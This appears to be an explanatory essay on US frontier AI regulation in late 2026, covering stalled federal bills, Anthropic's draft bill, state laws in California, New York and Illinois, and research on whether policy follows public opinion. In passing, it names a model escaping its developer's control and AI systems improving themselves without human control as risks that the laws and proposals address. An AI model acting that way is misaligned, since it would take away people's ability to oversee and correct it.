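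In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Congress had not passed any of the major bills by early December, and any it doesn't pass before the new members take their seats in January will lapse.

### Anthropic's draft

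On October 16 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than what Congress was already considering. Under the bill, outside evaluators would not need a license. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

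The Senate draft would therefore let the government act first and leave the company to sue, while Anthropic's draft would let the company release its model unless the government persuaded a judge. "Imminent" is also a demanding standard for a product that nobody has used yet. But officials can misjudge a model, and a court hearing protects a company from a politically motivated ban.

Anthropic's draft, which remained one company's proposal, would also have overridden some state laws. After the criticism, the company conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

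Fox's questions can't show which approach voters prefer. Verasight found wide support for a federal power to block risky systems, which is more relevant but doesn't settle who should have to go to court.

### Trump and the call for a slowdown

In September the debate shifted from testing AI models to slowing AI down. Ortutay and Sanders reported that leaders of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and that Trump opposed it, arguing that China would gain an advantage. They also described an AP-NORC poll in which 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

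Trump's position conflicts with Fox's question on priorities, taken at face value, in which 77% of Republicans chose protecting public interests "even if it slows innovation". He could fairly reply that the question didn't mention China, but Fox's December version did, and respondents favored caution by a similar margin. Trump has more support among his core followers, who split evenly in Politico's May poll.

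The companies' support for a slowdown was also conditional. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would accept a pause in advanced AI development if it was verifiable and "truly global", including China. He thought such a pause unlikely. Without one, he wanted democracies to set their own pace through strong regulation and to hold China back with chip export controls and better security at AI companies. Amodei and Trump both treat China's progress as a limit on what the United States can do, but they disagree about how cautious export controls allow it to be at home.

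### What three states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The law targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Examples include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

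New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois passed SB 315, its frontier AI law, in the same spring as the Fox poll. The governor signed it in July, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Without audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company follows the framework it publishes.

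These laws can't be a response to the poll. California and New York enacted theirs in 2025. The Illinois bill had already passed when Obernolte and Trahan released their draft in early June, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), so its legislators had at most a few days to read Fox's results.

| Measure | Main terms | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
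| Trump's order of June 2 | Voluntary reviews of frontier models | Signed |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Published frameworks, independent audits, incident reports, a national standard | Introduced, not passed |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft (Senate) | Duty of care, power to block a release, override of state laws | Not passed |
| Anthropic's draft | Blocking only through a court, override of some state laws | Company proposal, under revision |
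| California SB 53 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The state laws are broadly in line with the poll's results. They put safety duties on companies, which 80% of voters would presumably want if they had to choose, and they come from state governments, which 81% thought should have at least some responsibility. Illinois's audits also come close to using independent experts, which people preferred in Navigator's survey.

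But the laws cover much less than the poll did. Fox asked about AI in general, while these laws apply to a handful of very large companies and mainly to rare disasters. They do little for a voter who takes "public interests" to mean keeping her job or her medical privacy. They are also a weak test of the trade-off that Fox described, because publishing a framework and reporting incidents costs a company with $500 million in revenue very little. A voter could support all three laws without giving up any noticeable amount of innovation. Requiring the government's permission before a release would be a real test, but the senators were still arguing over that power.

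### How often policy follows opinion

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time. Large and lasting shifts in opinion had the most effect. Pollsters mostly ask about prominent issues, on which politicians have the most reason to listen to the public, so the average law may follow opinion less closely than such studies suggest.

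Martin Gilens and Page reached a bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favored a specific change in national policy, and checked whether each change happened within four years. The views of average citizens seemed to matter when considered alone, but their influence fell to almost nothing once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and of organized interest groups.

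Critics accept much of the data but dispute this reading. Peter Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), points out that people with middle and high incomes usually want the same things, so average citizens mostly get what they want even if politicians listen only to the rich. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the proposals in that data. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Gilens and Page replied that getting your way because richer people happen to agree with you is not the same as having influence.

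The dispute matters less for AI than it might seem. It turns on cases where the rich and the middle disagree, and Fox published no results by income. A less disputed finding from the same data is more useful here. Even when 80% of the public favored a change, it happened within four years only about 43% of the time, because American government has so many points at which a proposal can stall. If the chance were spread evenly over the four years, the probability of a change in any half-year would be

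1 − 0.57^(1/8) ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. By that rough standard, six months without a federal law is normal and says little about whether one will come. The estimate may even be generous, because Gilens and Page used questions about specific proposals and Fox's was much vaguer.

States don't automatically follow majority opinion either. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), compared opinion with law on 39 policies and found that states did what their majorities wanted only about half the time. States matched opinion more often on issues that got more public attention, and when their legislatures had long sessions, good pay and large staffs. California, New York and Illinois all have such legislatures, which may help explain why they acted early. But all three also have Democratic governors and legislatures, and three states are too few to separate the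 effect of party control from the effects of these other factors.

### Why Washington was slow

The simplest explanation is that only 2% of voters call AI the country's biggest issue, so a member of Congress who does nothing about it risks little. This fits the research and helps explain why Congress could wait, but it is a weaker explanation of why the bills stalled when they did. By September, members of both parties were demanding votes, and in October Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though it still ranked behind inflation and the economy.

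Disagreement over who should regulate fits the events better. The June draft lost much of its potential support over preemption, and the Senate talks stalled over who would run the tests. Lawmakers were divided even within their own parties, according to *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026). Voters are also divided when pollsters make them choose one regulator, but most would accept several. The deadlock therefore seems to come more from Congress and the groups that lobby it than from the public.

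In May, lobbying calls from technology executives helped to stop the first testing order. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, wrote in a post quoted by Newsweek, "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it." Anthropic's draft gives some support to his complaint that chief executives write their own rules.

But the industry was divided. AI companies and their executives were funding rival super PACs, and industry groups opposed the June draft even though it offered them the preemption many had asked for. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the better-funded side had only a slight advantage, while whoever defended existing policy had a large one. This may explain how lobbying can matter without either side winning, because a company that wants no federal law gets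 that result as long as the others keep disagreeing.

The race with China explains the president's resistance better than it explains Congress's delay. It is a serious argument against a pause, because a rival that kept going would gain whatever time American companies gave up. But most of the bills in Congress relied on audits and incident reports, which take up little of a developer's time, so the argument is much weaker against them. It does persuade some voters, since caution won much more narrowly when Napolitan News Service asked voters to weigh strict rules against the risk of a Chinese lead.

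Finally, some would say that a general wish for regulation gave Congress no mandate for any particular law, because every actual bill has costs and details that the poll left out. The AI Policy Institute's survey partly supports this view, since the number of voters who wanted federal oversight depended on how it was described, but every version had a majority. The lack of a mandate is a good reason for Congress to choose carefully between the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft, but it is a poor reason to pass neither.

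The midterm results changed who will make that choice. The incoming majority argues that AI's rapid growth demands action, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026). *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen, the Maryland senator challenging Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, has promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create. Hickenlooper wants a plan ready on the first day and would consider banning AI systems that improve themselves without human control. In the House, two Democrats and a Republican are starting an AI safety caucus, which has no power to pass a bill but can build support for one.

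Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so any ordinary bill would need at least four Republican votes. It would then need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.
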